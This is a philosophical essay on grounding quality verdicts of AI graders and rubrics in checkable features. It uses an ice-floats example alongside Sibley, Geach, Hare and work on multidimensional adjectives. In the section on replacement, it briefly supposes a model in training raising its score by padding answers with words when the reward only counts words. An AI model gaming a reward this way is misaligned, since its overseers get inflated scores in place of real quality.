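# Grounding judgements of the quality of AI outputs in checkable features

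## Verdicts, features and four ways to connect them

Evaluating the output of an AI system means judging how well a piece of text, code or other work answers a request. For some requests, a program can compare the output with a known right answer. Most writing has no single right answer, so a person, or a language model in their place, reads the output and calls it good, elegant or better than another. Researchers now often try to support or replace such judgements by listing features that an output should have and checking them one at a time. Philosophers have argued for much longer, mostly using pictures and poems as examples, about how the judgement that something is good or beautiful relates to plain facts about it.

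Suppose a user asks for an explanation, in about 150 words, of why ice floats, for a reader with no science background. Two answers come back, each 150 words long, and both give these facts. Water is made of tiny particles called molecules. They crowd together in the liquid, but when water freezes they lock into a pattern with gaps in it. The same water then takes up about 9 percent more room, which is why a full bottle splits in the freezer. Ice therefore weighs less than an equal volume of water, so it floats. The volume of ice above the surface equals the volume the water gained in freezing.

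The plodding answer gives these facts in textbook order. It opens with "Ice floats because ice is less dense than water", defines density, and then gives each remaining fact its own sentence, usually starting with "Water" or "Ice". The bottle appears near the end as an example, and the last sentence is "That is why ice floats." The elegant answer opens with the bottle. Most readers know that it splits, so they already know that water takes up more room when it freezes. The same amount of water then fills more space, so ice is lighter for its size. The answer never uses the word "density" and mentions molecules only to explain the extra room, comparing them to a crowd that stops jostling and keeps at arm's length from one another. It ends with an ice cube in a glass, where the part above the surface is the extra room that split the bottle.

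The elegant answer has the same facts and length as the plodding one, so a grader who prefers it has to point to other features, such as the order of the facts, the missing technical term, the household example at the start and the use of that example at the end.

### Verdicts, criteria and graders

A verdict is an overall evaluation of an output, such as "good", "elegant" or "better than the other". In *Aesthetic and Non‐Aesthetic*, first published in 1965, the philosopher Frank Sibley (2001) used the word more narrowly, for purely evaluative judgements, and treated aesthetic judgements as a separate class. The wider sense suits AI grading because graders make both kinds of judgement.

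A non-evaluative feature is a property of an output, or of its relation to the request, that someone can state without praising or criticizing the output. The elegant answer has 150 words, omits "density" and mentions a bottle in its first and last sentences. It also contains no term that a reader without a science background would have to look up. This last feature depends on the request as well as the answer. "The image of the crowd is apt" does not state a non-evaluative feature, because "apt" is praise.

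A checkable criterion is a condition that competent graders can apply with high agreement and without first forming the overall verdict. "Stays under 160 words" qualifies easily. "Defines every technical term before using it" probably does too, though graders may disagree about which terms are technical. "Flows well" is doubtful, since a grader may well decide whether an answer flows by first deciding how good the answer is.

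A rubric is a written set of criteria for grading an output, with or without weights. The idea comes from educational measurement. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) apply it to language models. They require a rubric's criteria to be stated in natural language, organised through explicit relationships, divided into mutually independent units and designed for independent and reproducible evaluation. They call the last property verifiability, which is close to checkability. Rubrics range from a few graded dimensions to long lists of yes-or-no checks. A grader who gives only an overall verdict, without a rubric, is grading holistically. In a direct comparison, the grader says only which of two outputs is better.

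An AI grader is a language model used as an evaluator; the literature calls it an LLM judge, from "large language model". You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, write the basic case as a function, ŷ = J(x, C), where x is the output under evaluation, C is the accompanying context (the request, perhaps a rubric or a sample answer) and ŷ is the verdict. According to Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, the instructions in C take four main forms: give a score, answer a yes-or-no question, compare two outputs, or pick from several options. Some comparisons allow a tie, and some separate "both good" from "both bad".

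Developers use these verdicts to compare models on benchmarks, to filter machine-written training data, and as the reward in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which an algorithm adjusts a model towards outputs that score higher. In mathematics and programming, an automatic check of correctness can supply that reward, but an explanation of why ice floats has no single correct answer to check against. Older automatic metrics such as BLEU, for translation, and ROUGE, for summaries, get round this by measuring how many words and phrases an output shares with a reference text. The plodding and elegant answers would each lose marks if the other were the reference, because only the plodding one uses the word "density" and only the elegant one mentions a crowd. Gu and colleagues link this reliance on shared wording to the metrics' poor performance on stories and instructional texts.

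So there is a practical reason to want firmer grounds than "this one is better", and features seem able to provide them. But a grader who points to a feature could be making any of four different claims. Dependence is the claim that two outputs cannot differ in quality without differing in some feature of their text or context. Prediction is the claim that the verdict can be predicted from features. Justification is the claim that features give someone a reason to accept the verdict. Replacement is the claim that a procedure over features can produce the verdict without any overall judgement. People move from one claim to another, though evidence for one is often weak evidence for the next.

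### Dependence

The technical name for dependence is supervenience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) gives the slogan "there cannot be an A-difference without a B-difference", where A might be quality and B the non-evaluative features. "Cannot" makes this a stronger claim than that no two things have so far been found that differ in A but not in B.

In 1952 the moral philosopher R. M. Hare gave the classic illustration, which Franzén quotes in full in *Non-factualism and Evaluative Supervenience*. Two pictures hang side by side, one a replica of the other. A visitor may say that they are exactly alike except that one is signed. If the visitor says that they are exactly alike except that one is good, listeners will want to know what makes the difference, and "nothing, just that" is not an acceptable answer. A signed picture must also differ in its paint, but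 that follows from the meaning of "signed", whereas on Hare's view the meaning of "good" does not settle which features make a picture good. Franzén finds the same oddity with "elegant", "tasty" and "funny".

The ice answers work the same way. If a grader calls one answer elegant and a word-for-word copy plodding, for the same request and the same reader, the grader has made a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Judgment* separates three versions of this point, which compare two objects, one object at two times, and an object as it is with how it might have been. An editor cannot make the plodding answer elegant without changing anything else about it. Nor could that answer have been elegant with the same words, request and reader.

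Philosophers state the claim in a strong and a weak form. Under strong supervenience, necessarily, anything with an evaluative property F has some non-evaluative property G, and necessarily everything with G has F. Weak supervenience omits the second "necessarily", so the link between G and F has to hold only within each possible world, and an exact double of the elegant answer could be plodding in another. Hare accepted only the weak form, partly because he thought our taste might have been different. Franzén shares the now common view that this was a mistake. On that view, if St Francis was a good man, there could not have been a man just like him in every other respect who was not good.

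More importantly for grading, either form allows G to be as large as the entire text together with the entire context. Dependence then guarantees only that exact duplicates deserve the same verdict, so two answers that differ by a comma could deserve different ones. It also does not identify which features matter. As Ottobre (2018) points out in *Aesthetic Supervenience*, supervenience does not distinguish the features that give an object an aesthetic property from those that do not. For this reason, some philosophers reserve the word "dependence" for a stronger relation, in which a thing is beautiful *because of* its other features. A sphere's surface area and volume supervene on each other because neither can vary without the other, but this covariation alone cannot establish which of them, if either, explains the other.

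Philosophers of art disagree about how much context belongs in the base. Kendall Walton argued that a work's origins count, and Nick Zangwill resisted that view. For AI outputs, the base must include at least the request, because the same 150 words that made up the elegant answer would be a bad answer for an examiner who asked for a definition of density. But Ottobre reports the objection that if the base includes a work's full history, only the work itself shares all its features, and the claim becomes true but empty. The objection has less force if a researcher includes only a short, fixed list of context, such as the request and a description of the reader.

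The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience in Ethics* describes a further difficulty with the base for moral properties. If the base includes all properties, supervenience is trivial, because any difference in goodness is itself a difference in the base. One remedy is to include only properties that descriptive words can express, but a language may lack words for some differences that matter. Written answers avoid part of this problem because a transcript contains all of their text, but it omits the reader's knowledge and patience, which are much harder to write down.

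An AI grader has access only to x and C. If C omits the fact that the reader has no science background, two answers that differ in quality can look identical to the grader, however carefully it reads them. You and colleagues describe the same limit with medical facts, where a grader may be unable to tell from the supplied material whether a dosage agrees with current prescribing information. Graders are also unstable. Gu and colleagues warn that small changes in a prompt can change an AI grader's output, so the same answer might get a 7 with one wording of the prompt and an 8 with another. At least one of those scores is wrong, but this does not refute dependence, which concerns how good the answer is.

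### Prediction

Suppose that a researcher collects 200 answers to the ice request, each with a grader's score, and finds that the longer answers usually score higher. Word count then predicts this grader's verdicts on this kind of answer. Prediction is always relative in this way to a grader and a population of outputs, and a researcher can only establish it by looking at data. (Length is a real worry with human and AI graders alike.)

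Dependence provides no such pattern. If the G that an answer's elegance depends on is its complete text, knowing G lets someone predict elegance only in exact copies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on aesthetic judgment, many philosophers of art hold that aesthetic properties depend on non-aesthetic ones, but that no interesting laws lead from the non-aesthetic to the aesthetic. An interesting law would let someone predict that a thing is beautiful from a non-aesthetic description of it.

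Forecasting verdicts could still work even if there are no laws of taste. A law must hold for every case of a given kind, but a forecast can be useful if it picks the grader's preferred answer in 70 percent of pairs. The philosophical view does suggest that such a model is likely to fail where a change in wording affects the verdict much more than the features. Replacing "the extra room that split the bottle" with "the aforementioned volumetric surplus" barely changes most feature counts, but it could change the verdict a good deal.

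### Justification

"It has 170 words" is a poor explanation of why an answer is good, even if length predicts the scores well. The correlation could arise in several ways. Longer answers may more often explain the gaps between the molecules, which does count in an answer's favour. Or the grader may mistake length for effort. One way to test whether length itself makes an answer better is to add thirty words of repetition to the plodding answer. The predicted score rises, but the repetition gives no reason to think the answer is better. If anything, it counts against the answer, since the request was for about 150 words.

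The bottle, one of the features that the grader pointed to at the start, gives a reader without science something familiar to reason from. That bears on whether the answer does what the request asked, and someone who had missed it could come to share the verdict by noticing it. Sibley's *Aesthetic Concepts* (1959) described this practice in art criticism. People say that a thing is "delicate because of its pastel shades and curving lines", and anyone with normal eyesight can find the shades and the lines. If a critic offers no such explanation, it is legitimate to ask for one, though an answer may be hard to find. A good critic often points out the feature that the rest of the audience had responded to without identifying it.

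How this can work is an old puzzle. Aesthetic judgements seem to rest on perception, on having looked at the picture or read the answer, yet people give reasons for them as they would for a conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of the Aesthetic* (2009) lists this tension among the questions that have divided aesthetic theories. However the puzzle is resolved, a feature can also help justify a favourable verdict on one answer while predicting low scores across the whole set. Among the 200 answers, many of those that open with a household object might do so clumsily, for example with an irrelevant bathtub. Opening with a household object would then predict low scores, but it would still be part of why the elegant answer is good.

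### Replacement

Replacement is the most demanding of the four ways. A grader or a program checks the answer against a list of features, and an aggregation rule combines the results into one score, without anyone judging directly how good the answer is.

The last sentence of the elegant answer shows why a feature that justifies a verdict may be of no use in such a procedure. It returns to the bottle from the opening and gives the reader a way to see the effect in a glass, which a grader can cite as a good reason for the verdict. But if that reason is turned into the check "Does the last sentence return to the subject of the first?", the plodding answer passes too, because it opens by stating that ice floats and closes with "That is why ice floats." The author of the rubric could tighten the wording, perhaps to "returns to the opening and tells the reader something new about it", but then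 a grader has to decide what would be new to this reader and whether a trivial addition counts. Further tightening might solve that too. The original reason is good whether or not it does, because the grader gave it after reading this answer and didn't propose it as a test for others.

Replacement can also succeed where justification fails, though only in the limited sense of reproducing the verdicts. Suppose a program that only counts words happens to match the grader's verdict on all 200 ice answers. It produces the verdicts without any overall judgement, but it gives no reason to accept them. It might be good enough for sorting another batch from the same source, but it would be a poor reward in training, where a model could raise its score by adding words.

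Existing positions differ on these connections. Chen and colleagues regard rubrics as a way to turn complex judgements of quality into structured, verifiable criteria, which is at least a step towards replacement. Sibley held that aesthetic qualities ultimately depend on non-aesthetic features and that critics rightly point to those features, but he concluded that nobody can verify an aesthetic judgement mechanically or by appeal to rules. Accepting dependence while rejecting replacement is consistent. However, his conclusion concerns words like "elegant", and it does not automatically apply to "good" as a verdict on an explanation that somebody requested for a purpose.

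## What "good" and "elegant" say about an answer

Whether the elegant answer about ice is good depends on who asked for it and why, unlike its word count. In *Good and Evil* (1956), the philosopher Peter Geach traced this difference to the logic of the word "good".

### "Good" needs a noun

Geach called an adjective predicative if a phrase containing it splits into two separate statements. "This is a red car" splits into "this is red" and "this is a car", so "red" is predicative. "This is a big flea" doesn't split this way. If it did, a big flea would be a big animal, since a flea is an animal, and it isn't. Geach called adjectives like "big" attributive, and he held that "good" and "bad" are always attributive.

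Geach's test for "good" uses two observers. One sees that a distant object is red, and a colour-blind friend with sharper eyes sees that it is a car, so together they know that it is a red car. They could not learn that it is a good car by combining one person's report that it is good with the other's report that it is a car. When someone says only "this is good", the listener has to supply a noun. "Thing" is too empty unless it stands in for a more specific noun, and Geach thought the same of "event".

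"Text" is not much better. The 150 words about the bottle are an answer, a piece of prose and perhaps a script for a short video, and could be good as one and poor as another. A grader told only to judge "this text" has to guess which of these to judge it as. Even "answer" is incomplete, because an answer responds to a particular question from a particular person.

In *Instrumental and Technical Goodness*, Georg Henrik von Wright argued that calling a tool good means saying it serves some purpose well, so both the purpose and "well" need explaining. A man who carves meat may also want smooth slices, a wish von Wright called the subjective setting of the purpose. Given that wish, a sharper knife is better for two reasons. Sharpness causes smooth cuts, which is a matter of fact, and a knife that cuts more smoothly necessarily serves his purpose better. For someone opening the pages of a book,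 sharpness is no particular advantage.

In the ice request, the purpose is to explain why ice floats, and the setting includes a reader without a science background and a limit of about 150 words. Whether the bottle helps such a reader follow the explanation is a causal question, and a grader can get it wrong. The user asked for an explanation that its intended reader can follow, so one that does this is better, other things being equal. Von Wright concluded that judgements like these are true or false even though they presuppose somebody's wishes. They can also refer to a particular user. For example, a knife with a small handle may really be better for someone with small hands. But a man who prefers a knife because it belonged to his grandfather is expressing a liking. He can't be mistaken about how well the knife serves its purpose, because he has made no claim about that.

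One objection to Geach is that people seem to call things bad without relying on a noun. A fraudulent email that persuades its victims to pay is a good fraudulent email, but it is still bad. Geach recognized that "good" need not be praise, since he remarked that calling a man a good burglar does not commend him. It is harder for him to explain why the email is bad, because the person who condemns it does not mean that it fails as an email. Von Wright's distinction between "poor" and "bad" helps explain this use. A hammer with a weak handle is poor, whereas one that drives nails well but damages the wood may be called bad, because it has an unwanted feature apart from how well it does its job. Similarly, an answer that explained the ice clearly but insulted the reader would be bad without being poor. Two graders could therefore give it opposite verdicts because one had judged only the explanation.

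### The meaning of "good" and the criteria for applying it

Urmson's *On Grading* (1950) argues that "good" has the same sense whatever it describes, though the criteria differ from one kind of thing to another. As the philosopher Brand Blanshard explains in *The Linguistic Retreat from Emotivism*, Urmson compares the word to a grading label. An apple is labelled "super" if it has a certain size, ripeness and colour. People who call a gun, a cricketer or a man good also use criteria, often without noticing.

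Official apple standards work much as he described. For the class above Class I, the European Commission's 2011 standard required apples of varieties in colour group A to be red over at least three quarters of their surface. Group B needed mixed red over at least half the surface, group C needed slight red colouring, a blush or stripes over at least a third, and group D had no minimum. An inspector who passed a green apple from group D and failed a half-red one from group A would have used the label consistently.

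According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare*, Hare held that "X is a good F" prescribes a choice to someone who is choosing an F. Where people agree on standards for Fs, the phrase also describes X. Calling a fire extinguisher good therefore conveys different information from calling a sonata good, but both commend the object.

Geach thought that commending was not part of the meaning of "good". Someone who cared nothing for cricket but understood the game could say what makes a good batting wicket without recommending one to anybody. A defender of Hare could reply that a person may know what "good hygrometer" means without knowing what hygrometers are for. That person cannot be describing anything, so the meaning they grasp must be the commendation. Geach answered that this person does not really know what the phrase means, only how to find out, just as someone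 can understand "the square of the number of people in Sark" without knowing how many people live there.

Squaring also illustrates his own view. Multiplying by the same number doesn't square every number, since 2 has to be multiplied by 2 and 3 by 3. "Square of" is still unambiguous, and each number has only one square. Similarly, no one description fits every good answer, but the request helps determine what a good answer to it would be like.

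Hare and Geach disagree about what "good" means, but both can explain why its criteria vary. When a request asks for a definition of density, one criterion is that the answer uses the word "density" correctly. For the ice request, a sensible criterion is that the answer explains any technical term it uses, and the elegant answer meets it by using almost none. A grader can apply both criteria without changing what "good" means, and a rubric can fail on a new request even if its author understood the word.

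People can also disagree about the criteria themselves. Urmson's example was a communist and a democrat who argue about whether Jones is a good man. Evidence can settle whether Jones pays his debts, but if they disagree about what makes a man good, they cannot settle it by appealing to the criteria in dispute. Urmson proposed asking which moral code is more enlightened, and he expected almost everyone to agree that health, wealth and happiness count in a code's favour. Blanshard objected that Urmson's own account undermined this solution. Urmson treated calling something good as an act of choice, which cannot be true or false, so choosing the criteria seems to be an act of choice too, which no evidence could support. Blanshard argued that if the criteria can be right, the verdict can be too.

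Graders of the ice answers can appeal to the user's request, a firmer standard than Jones's critics had. If one grader wants to reward scientific vocabulary, the other can point out that the user asked for an explanation for someone with no science background. But the user did not say how to weigh a memorable ending against a quick, direct answer.

### Agreement on every dimension, disagreement on the verdict

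D'Ambrosio and Hedden (2023), in *Multidimensional Adjectives*, call an adjective multidimensional if whether it applies depends on several underlying respects. Their main example is "healthy", which depends on the heart, the muscles, freedom from disease and more, and they also include "good". The linguist Galit Sassoon used corpus data to study how people interpret such adjectives. Sassoon (2013), in *A Typology of Multidimensional Adjectives*, counts "healthy" as multidimensional because one can ask "healthy in what respect?", but excludes "long" because it can concern time or space but never both at once.

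As D'Ambrosio and Hedden report it, Sassoon's account of how the respects combine starts with a threshold for each one. On this account, a person is healthy if they meet the threshold in every respect, sick if they meet it in at least one respect of sickness, and intelligent if they meet it in enough respects. Sassoon tentatively extended these rules to comparisons, which D'Ambrosio and Hedden think is a mistake. If "at least as healthy as" required doing at least as well in every respect, a person with a strong heart and weak muscles could never be compared with someone who had a weak heart and strong muscles. The two ice answers would usually be incomparable too, since each has its own advantages.

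D'Ambrosio and Hedden instead use an aggregation function, a rule (such as a weighted sum) that combines the rankings on separate dimensions into an overall ranking. The context excludes some rules, and those that remain are admissible. A comparison is determinately true if every admissible rule supports it.

Suppose two graders, Ruth and Tom, score the ice answers out of ten on three dimensions and agree on every score. The plodding answer is more direct, because its first sentence states the cause. The elegant one is slightly easier for the intended reader to follow and much easier to remember. Ruth gives half the total weight to memorability, and Tom gives half to directness.

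| | Plodding answer | Elegant answer | Ruth's weight | Tom's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directness | 9 | 5 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Ease of following | 6 | 7 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Memorability | 4 | 8 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Total with Ruth's weights | 5.75 | 7 | | |
| Total with Tom's weights | 7 | 6.25 | | |

Ruth prefers the elegant answer and Tom the plodding one. Neither has missed a feature of either answer, but they weigh the features differently, so further reading will not settle their disagreement. They could ask the user what the explanation is for. Tom's weights look better if it has to fit into a hurried conversation with a child, and Ruth's look better if the child should still know the reason next winter. But if the full context, including the request, leaves both sets of weights admissible, neither answer is determinately better. D'Ambrosio and Hedden draw on formal results about combining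 rankings to suggest that several admissible rules will often remain.

They call this vagueness in the comparative, and it raises a difficulty for both Geach and von Wright. Supplying the request, unlike squaring a number, may leave several rankings open. Von Wright thought that "better" is largely precise even where "good" is vague, because "smoother" is precise even though "smooth" is not. That is plausible for a knife judged only by its cut, but borderline cases return when there are several dimensions. An editor could take the elegant answer through twenty drafts, making each slightly more direct than the last and changing nothing else. The first draft is worse than the plodding answer by Tom's weights, and the last is better by anyone's, because it matches or beats the plodding answer on every dimension. No draft in between looks like the point at which the answer became better overall.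 D'Ambrosio and Hedden are inclined to think that, even in such cases, one of the two answers must be at least as good as the other, though it may be indeterminate which.

So Ruth can justify "more memorable" by pointing to the bottle at the end, but to justify "better" she also needs a reason for her weights. A rubric with fixed weights would make her and Tom agree, but only because both had adopted its weights, so their agreement would not show that either had been wrong before.

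### Thick and thin terms

Someone who is told that an answer is "good" but hasn't read it learns that it meets some standard, and has to guess which one from the request. Philosophers call "good" and "bad" thin words. They call words like "rambling" thick, because they describe and evaluate at once. Calling an answer "rambling" means that it wanders from the subject and that this is a fault. "Elegant" is also thick. It praises an answer and suggests, roughly, that the answer achieves a lot with little visible effort.

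Changing the request can reverse a thin verdict such as "good" without changing a thick one such as "elegant". The examiner who wanted a definition of density could call the answer about the bottle elegant and still give it no marks because it didn't do what was asked. What counts as elegant still depends on context, since an elegant proof and an elegant apology have little in common.

Philosophers disagree about whether the descriptive and evaluative parts of a thick term can be separated. If they can, "rambling" might mean "repeatedly leaves the subject" plus disapproval, and a rubric writer could turn the descriptive part into a check. But a comic monologue may leave its subject every few seconds without rambling, and so may an explanation that stops for three useful examples. The rubric writer could exclude such cases by adding "for no good reason", but that would make the description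 evaluative again.

In *Aesthetic Appraisal*, Simpson reports the opposing view, that aesthetic concepts are "indivisibly characterizing and evaluative". On a strong version of this view, someone who did not see what is wrong with rambling could not reliably apply the word "rambling" to new texts. Someone who thinks the description can be separated from the evaluation can reply that the description may just be long, and that nobody has shown that it doesn't exist. Sibley's claim that no list of non-aesthetic features guarantees elegance is a further claim, because even a separable description might not be expressible as such a list.

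A grader who answers "Is the answer rambling?" makes a small evaluation, and may need to know what the digressions were for. This is easy to miss in a rubric, where the question looks as factual as "Is it under 160 words?"

### What a verdict of taste states

Suppose Ruth calls the answer about the bottle elegant and Tom says it isn't. They have the same text, request and reader in mind, so they are applying "elegant" to the same noun.

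On the property account, the answer in its context either has elegance or lacks it, whatever Ruth and Tom feel. A verdict might also describe an answer without naming a property. *The Semantics of Good and Right as Gradable Adjectives* (2020) argues that "good" and "right" contribute cognitive meaning this way, as gradable adjectives do in general. That refinement doesn't affect the disagreement between Ruth and Tom, so the simpler property account is enough here.

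On the attitude account, the verdict is about the speaker's response. Pogge (2009) gives a version for the taste of food, in which "Strawberries are delicious" is short for a sentence ending "to me" or "to human beings", and so describes a relation between the fruit and somebody's tastes. Emotivists went further and held that an evaluative utterance expresses an attitude without stating anything true or false.

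The linguist Peter Lasersohn and the philosopher John MacFarlane developed different forms of the relativist account. On this account, "The answer is elegant" has the same content whoever says it, but it can be true relative to Ruth's standard of taste and false relative to Tom's.

The main argument for relativism starts from faultless disagreement, in which two people disagree and neither says anything false. Here is the argument applied to Ruth and Tom.

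1. Ruth and Tom disagree, because she asserts that the answer is elegant and he denies exactly that.
2. Neither has made a mistake. Both have read carefully and know who asked for the answer.
3. If elegance is a property that the answer has or lacks regardless of taste, one of them has said something false and so has made a mistake.
4. If Ruth means only "elegant to me" and Tom means only "not elegant to me", both may be right, but they do not disagree. Two people who say "I am hungry" and "I am not hungry" do not disagree either.
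5. So the property account conflicts with premise 2 and the attitude account with premise 1. Relativism can keep both, since Tom denies the very statement that Ruth makes, and each of them is right by their own standard.

Premise 2 is the easiest to doubt. D'Ambrosio and Hedden reply that vagueness can make a disagreement look faultless, because speakers can make a vague word precise in different ways without making an obvious mistake. For example, Ruth may give more weight to economy and Tom to plain order. Two people can also disagree about whether a man with thinning hair is bald without either being obviously wrong, yet few would conclude that baldness is relative to taste. The argument depends on neither speaker being mistaken, which is a stronger claim than neither being obviously mistaken.

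This reply works well for disagreements about weights. It works less well if Ruth enjoys the image of the crowd at arm's length and Tom finds it irritating, because they then disagree about a single ingredient. A defender of the property account could still say that one of them lacks the sensitivity to judge the image, but would need evidence other than the disagreement itself.

Premise 4 is also open to challenge. If Ruth and Tom have to choose one answer for a school website, their attitudes conflict even if each has only reported a liking, and an attitude theorist may say that their disagreement is just this conflict. Pogge's other completion, "to human beings", makes their dispute factual, but then one of them is probably wrong about people and premise 2 fails. For the relativist, it is less clear what Tom is still denying once he grants that Ruth's statement is true by her standard.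 Relativists usually respond that Tom assesses the statement by his own standard, by which it is false.

The features Ruth points to serve a different purpose on each account. If elegance is a property of the answer, the bottle's return in the last sentence can be evidence that the answer has it, and Tom may be wrong if he remains unmoved. If she means "elegant to me", she hardly needs evidence, though the bottle's return may explain her response and lead Tom to share it. If she means "elegant to human beings", a survey of readers would be better evidence than her close reading. Blanshard complained that on the emotivist account, reasons can only cause a change in attitude, because the speaker has asserted nothing for them to support.

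For a relativist, features justify a verdict once a standard is given. The missing technical term is a reason to call the answer "elegant" by a standard of economy, but it doesn't establish that Tom ought to adopt that standard. When someone has requested the answer, their standard is at least a natural candidate for the one that should count. If the person who asked about ice finds the bottle tiresome, Ruth may still be right that the ending returns to the opening, but that gives them little reason to call the answer better.

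## Whether any list of features entails that an essay is elegant

A list of features entails that an essay is elegant if any essay with every feature on the list must be elegant. Someone with such a list could establish that an essay was elegant from a report of its features, without reading it. In "Aesthetic Concepts", Sibley argued that no such list exists for "elegant", "graceful", "delicate" or any other word that requires taste to apply. By taste he meant an ability to notice things, which people with good eyesight and normal intelligence may lack. He set aside questions of personal liking.

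### Sibley's argument

Sibley began with words that do have conditions for their use. "Square" is strictly defined as a shape with four equal sides and four right angles. "Intelligent" has no such definition, but being good at chess can only count towards intelligence. Once someone has enough abilities of this sort, nobody who understands the word can deny that they are intelligent. Offer and acceptance make a contract unless something such as fraud, duress or lunacy voids it, and nobody can give a complete list of what might. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called concepts like this defeasible. Offer and acceptance are still enough once it is known that nothing voids the contract.

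The argument that "elegant" differs from all of these words has five steps.

1. A thing is elegant because of features that people can find in it without using taste.
2. If conditions governed "elegant", some set of those features would be enough for it, at least when no voiding feature is present.
3. For any such set, a thing could have all the features and still not be elegant.
4. Excluding the voiding features does not help. A thing could have every feature that usually goes with elegance and none that usually goes against it, and still not be elegant.
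5. So conditions do not govern "elegant", except negatively: some descriptions rule it out.

Sibley's examples are mostly vases, paintings and poems. Someone told that a vase is pale pink, gently curved and lightly mottled does not have to admit that it is delicate. Pale colour, slimness and lightness are as typical of insipid things as of delicate ones. A painting with all the features people associate with energy may have no particular character. Regular metre makes one poem powerful and another monotonous, and critics give the metre as the reason in both cases. A failed imitation of Degas may share more non-aesthetic features with a successful one than either shares with a good Fragonard.

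These examples support steps 3 and 4 but do not prove them. Sibley rejected one obvious explanation, that English has too few words for shades and curves. He thought nobody could state the conditions even with a sample of every shade, because a shade that makes one picture delicate can spoil another.

Sibley's example of a negative condition is a painting that consists only of one or two bars of very pale blue and grey on a pale fawn ground. It can't be garish, and someone who thought from this description that it might be would seem not to understand the word. Simpson thinks it would be clearer to say that being bright or vivid is a necessary condition of being garish, which is compatible with everything else in Sibley's theory.

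### Shortening the ice answer

Suppose that an early draft of the elegant ice answer had 220 words and told the story of the bottle twice. Cutting the repetition brought it down to 150 words and made it elegant. Further cuts could lead to this version, which has 29 words:

Full bottles split in freezers because water takes up about 9 percent more room when it freezes. This also makes ice lighter for its size than water, so it floats with some of it above the surface.

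This is curt. Somebody who had noticed that the first cuts improved the draft might have proposed that an answer is elegant if it gives the facts in few words. The curt version is a counterexample, so they add a minimum length. But here is a version with 24 words:

"The extra room that splits a full bottle in the freezer is the part of an ice cube that sticks out of the water."

It is shorter than the curt version and much more elegant, though it leaves out too much to be a good answer. A minimum length that excluded the curt version would also exclude this one. Requiring connecting words wouldn't work either, since an editor could join the five curt sentences with "because" and "so" and get a plodding answer.

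These failures do not establish step 3, because a more patient author might do better. But they do show that the author makes each repair by reading a new version and using taste to decide that it is not elegant. They also suggest why Sibley could find negative conditions so easily. A list that guarantees elegance has to exclude every way of failing to be elegant, while a list that rules elegance out needs to describe only one. For example, an explanation that consists of a single sentence repeated fifteen times is not elegant.

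### Shapelessness

In 1981 the philosopher John McDowell made a similar point about evaluative words in general. Väyrynen's *Shapelessness in Context* quotes the central passage. McDowell observed that even if cruelty depends on non-evaluative features, there may be no way to say in non-evaluative words what all cruel acts have in common. We may need the concept of cruelty itself to group just those acts together. If so, someone who had only a long list of cruel acts, described without evaluation, could not reliably tell which new acts are cruel. Philosophers call such words shapeless.

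One of Väyrynen's examples comes from Margaret Little. Kicking a dog, teasing a sensitive person and forgetting to invite someone to a party may all be cruel, while giving someone a painful spinal tap is not. "Curt" seems similar. A two-word reply can be curt, and so can a full page of clipped sentences, but two words may be exactly what a hurried reader wanted.

McDowell's opponents separated the description in a thick word from the evaluation. *Disentangling the Thick Concept Argument* gives the formula of two of them, Charles Stevenson and R. M. Hare, who held that to call something X is to say that it has certain purely descriptive qualities and that the speaker approves or disapproves of it because of them. *Shapelessness and the Thick* (Roberts 2011) sets out a version for "tactful", in which an act is tactful if and only if it has some non-evaluative property T and is good in virtue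 of having T. The words "in virtue of" are needed because an act could have T and be good for an unrelated reason. If "tactful" is shapeless, there is no T to state.

Simon Blackburn separated description from attitude differently. Roberts reports his view that there are no thick concepts, only loaded terms, whose evaluative aspect is not part of the concept they express. For example, "curt" might express a concept of brevity, and a speaker's disapproval would come with the word but not be part of that concept. Blackburn also denied that the meanings of words have to settle which features make a thing good. He wrote in 1984 that deciding this takes moral standards, and that "bad people moralize badly, but need not be confused". By analogy, Tom could admire the curt ice answer and call it elegant because his taste is poor, even though he understands the word perfectly well.

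How far this answers McDowell depends on what shapelessness means. Väyrynen distinguishes a claim about meaning from a stronger claim about the things themselves. The first is that the meaning of "elegant" contains no list of features. This could be true even if careful inquiry found something non-evaluative that all elegant answers share, much as a hedonist claims to have found that all good things are pleasant. Blackburn can easily accept this claim. The stronger claim is that even the best inquiry would find no such feature. Väyrynen knows of no direct argument for it in the literature, and McDowell claimed only to be removing a prejudice against the idea.

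Väyrynen also argues that shapelessness, if it is real, has little to do with evaluation. "Painful" is not an evaluative word, but no description that avoids the idea of pain seems to cover all its uses. Philosophers have had trouble defining even "horse" and "red". In biology, knocking out a gene may have no effect on the structure it normally helps to build, so concepts for body structures may have no equivalent at the level of genes. So the praise in "elegant" may not be what makes the word hard to define.

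A criterion can be checkable even if nobody can list the features behind it, as long as graders can agree on whether it applies without first judging the answer's quality. For example, they can agree that a story contains a horse without having a definition of "horse" or deciding whether the story is any good. "Elegant" is still a poor check, because graders often disagree about it and have to judge much of the answer's quality to apply it.

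### Critics who find conditions

Sibley's claim covers a mixed set of words, and some of them seem to have conditions. The philosopher Eddy Zemach objected that people draw aesthetic conclusions from descriptions every day, such as when someone hears the plot of a film and concludes that it is dramatic. Kulka, in *Why Aesthetic Value Judgements Cannot Be Justified*, agrees with Zemach about words that classify without praising or blaming, such as "tragic", "dramatic" and "Gothic". A person who has never seen Notre-Dame can work out that it is Gothic from a description of its pointed arches, ribbed vault and flying buttresses.

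Kulka also agrees about negative evaluations. If the first three minutes of a play repeat without change for two hours, the play is boring. Sibley allowed in a footnote that describing a face as having a wart-covered nose and a greenish pallor might be enough to establish that the face is hideous, but he thought such cases were rare. Kulka thinks they are common and offers three conditions for kitsch: it depicts something charged with stock emotions, viewers identify the subject instantly, and the depiction does not substantially enrich their associations with it. The third condition is doubtful as an example, because deciding what counts as enrichment may require the discernment Sibley had in mind.

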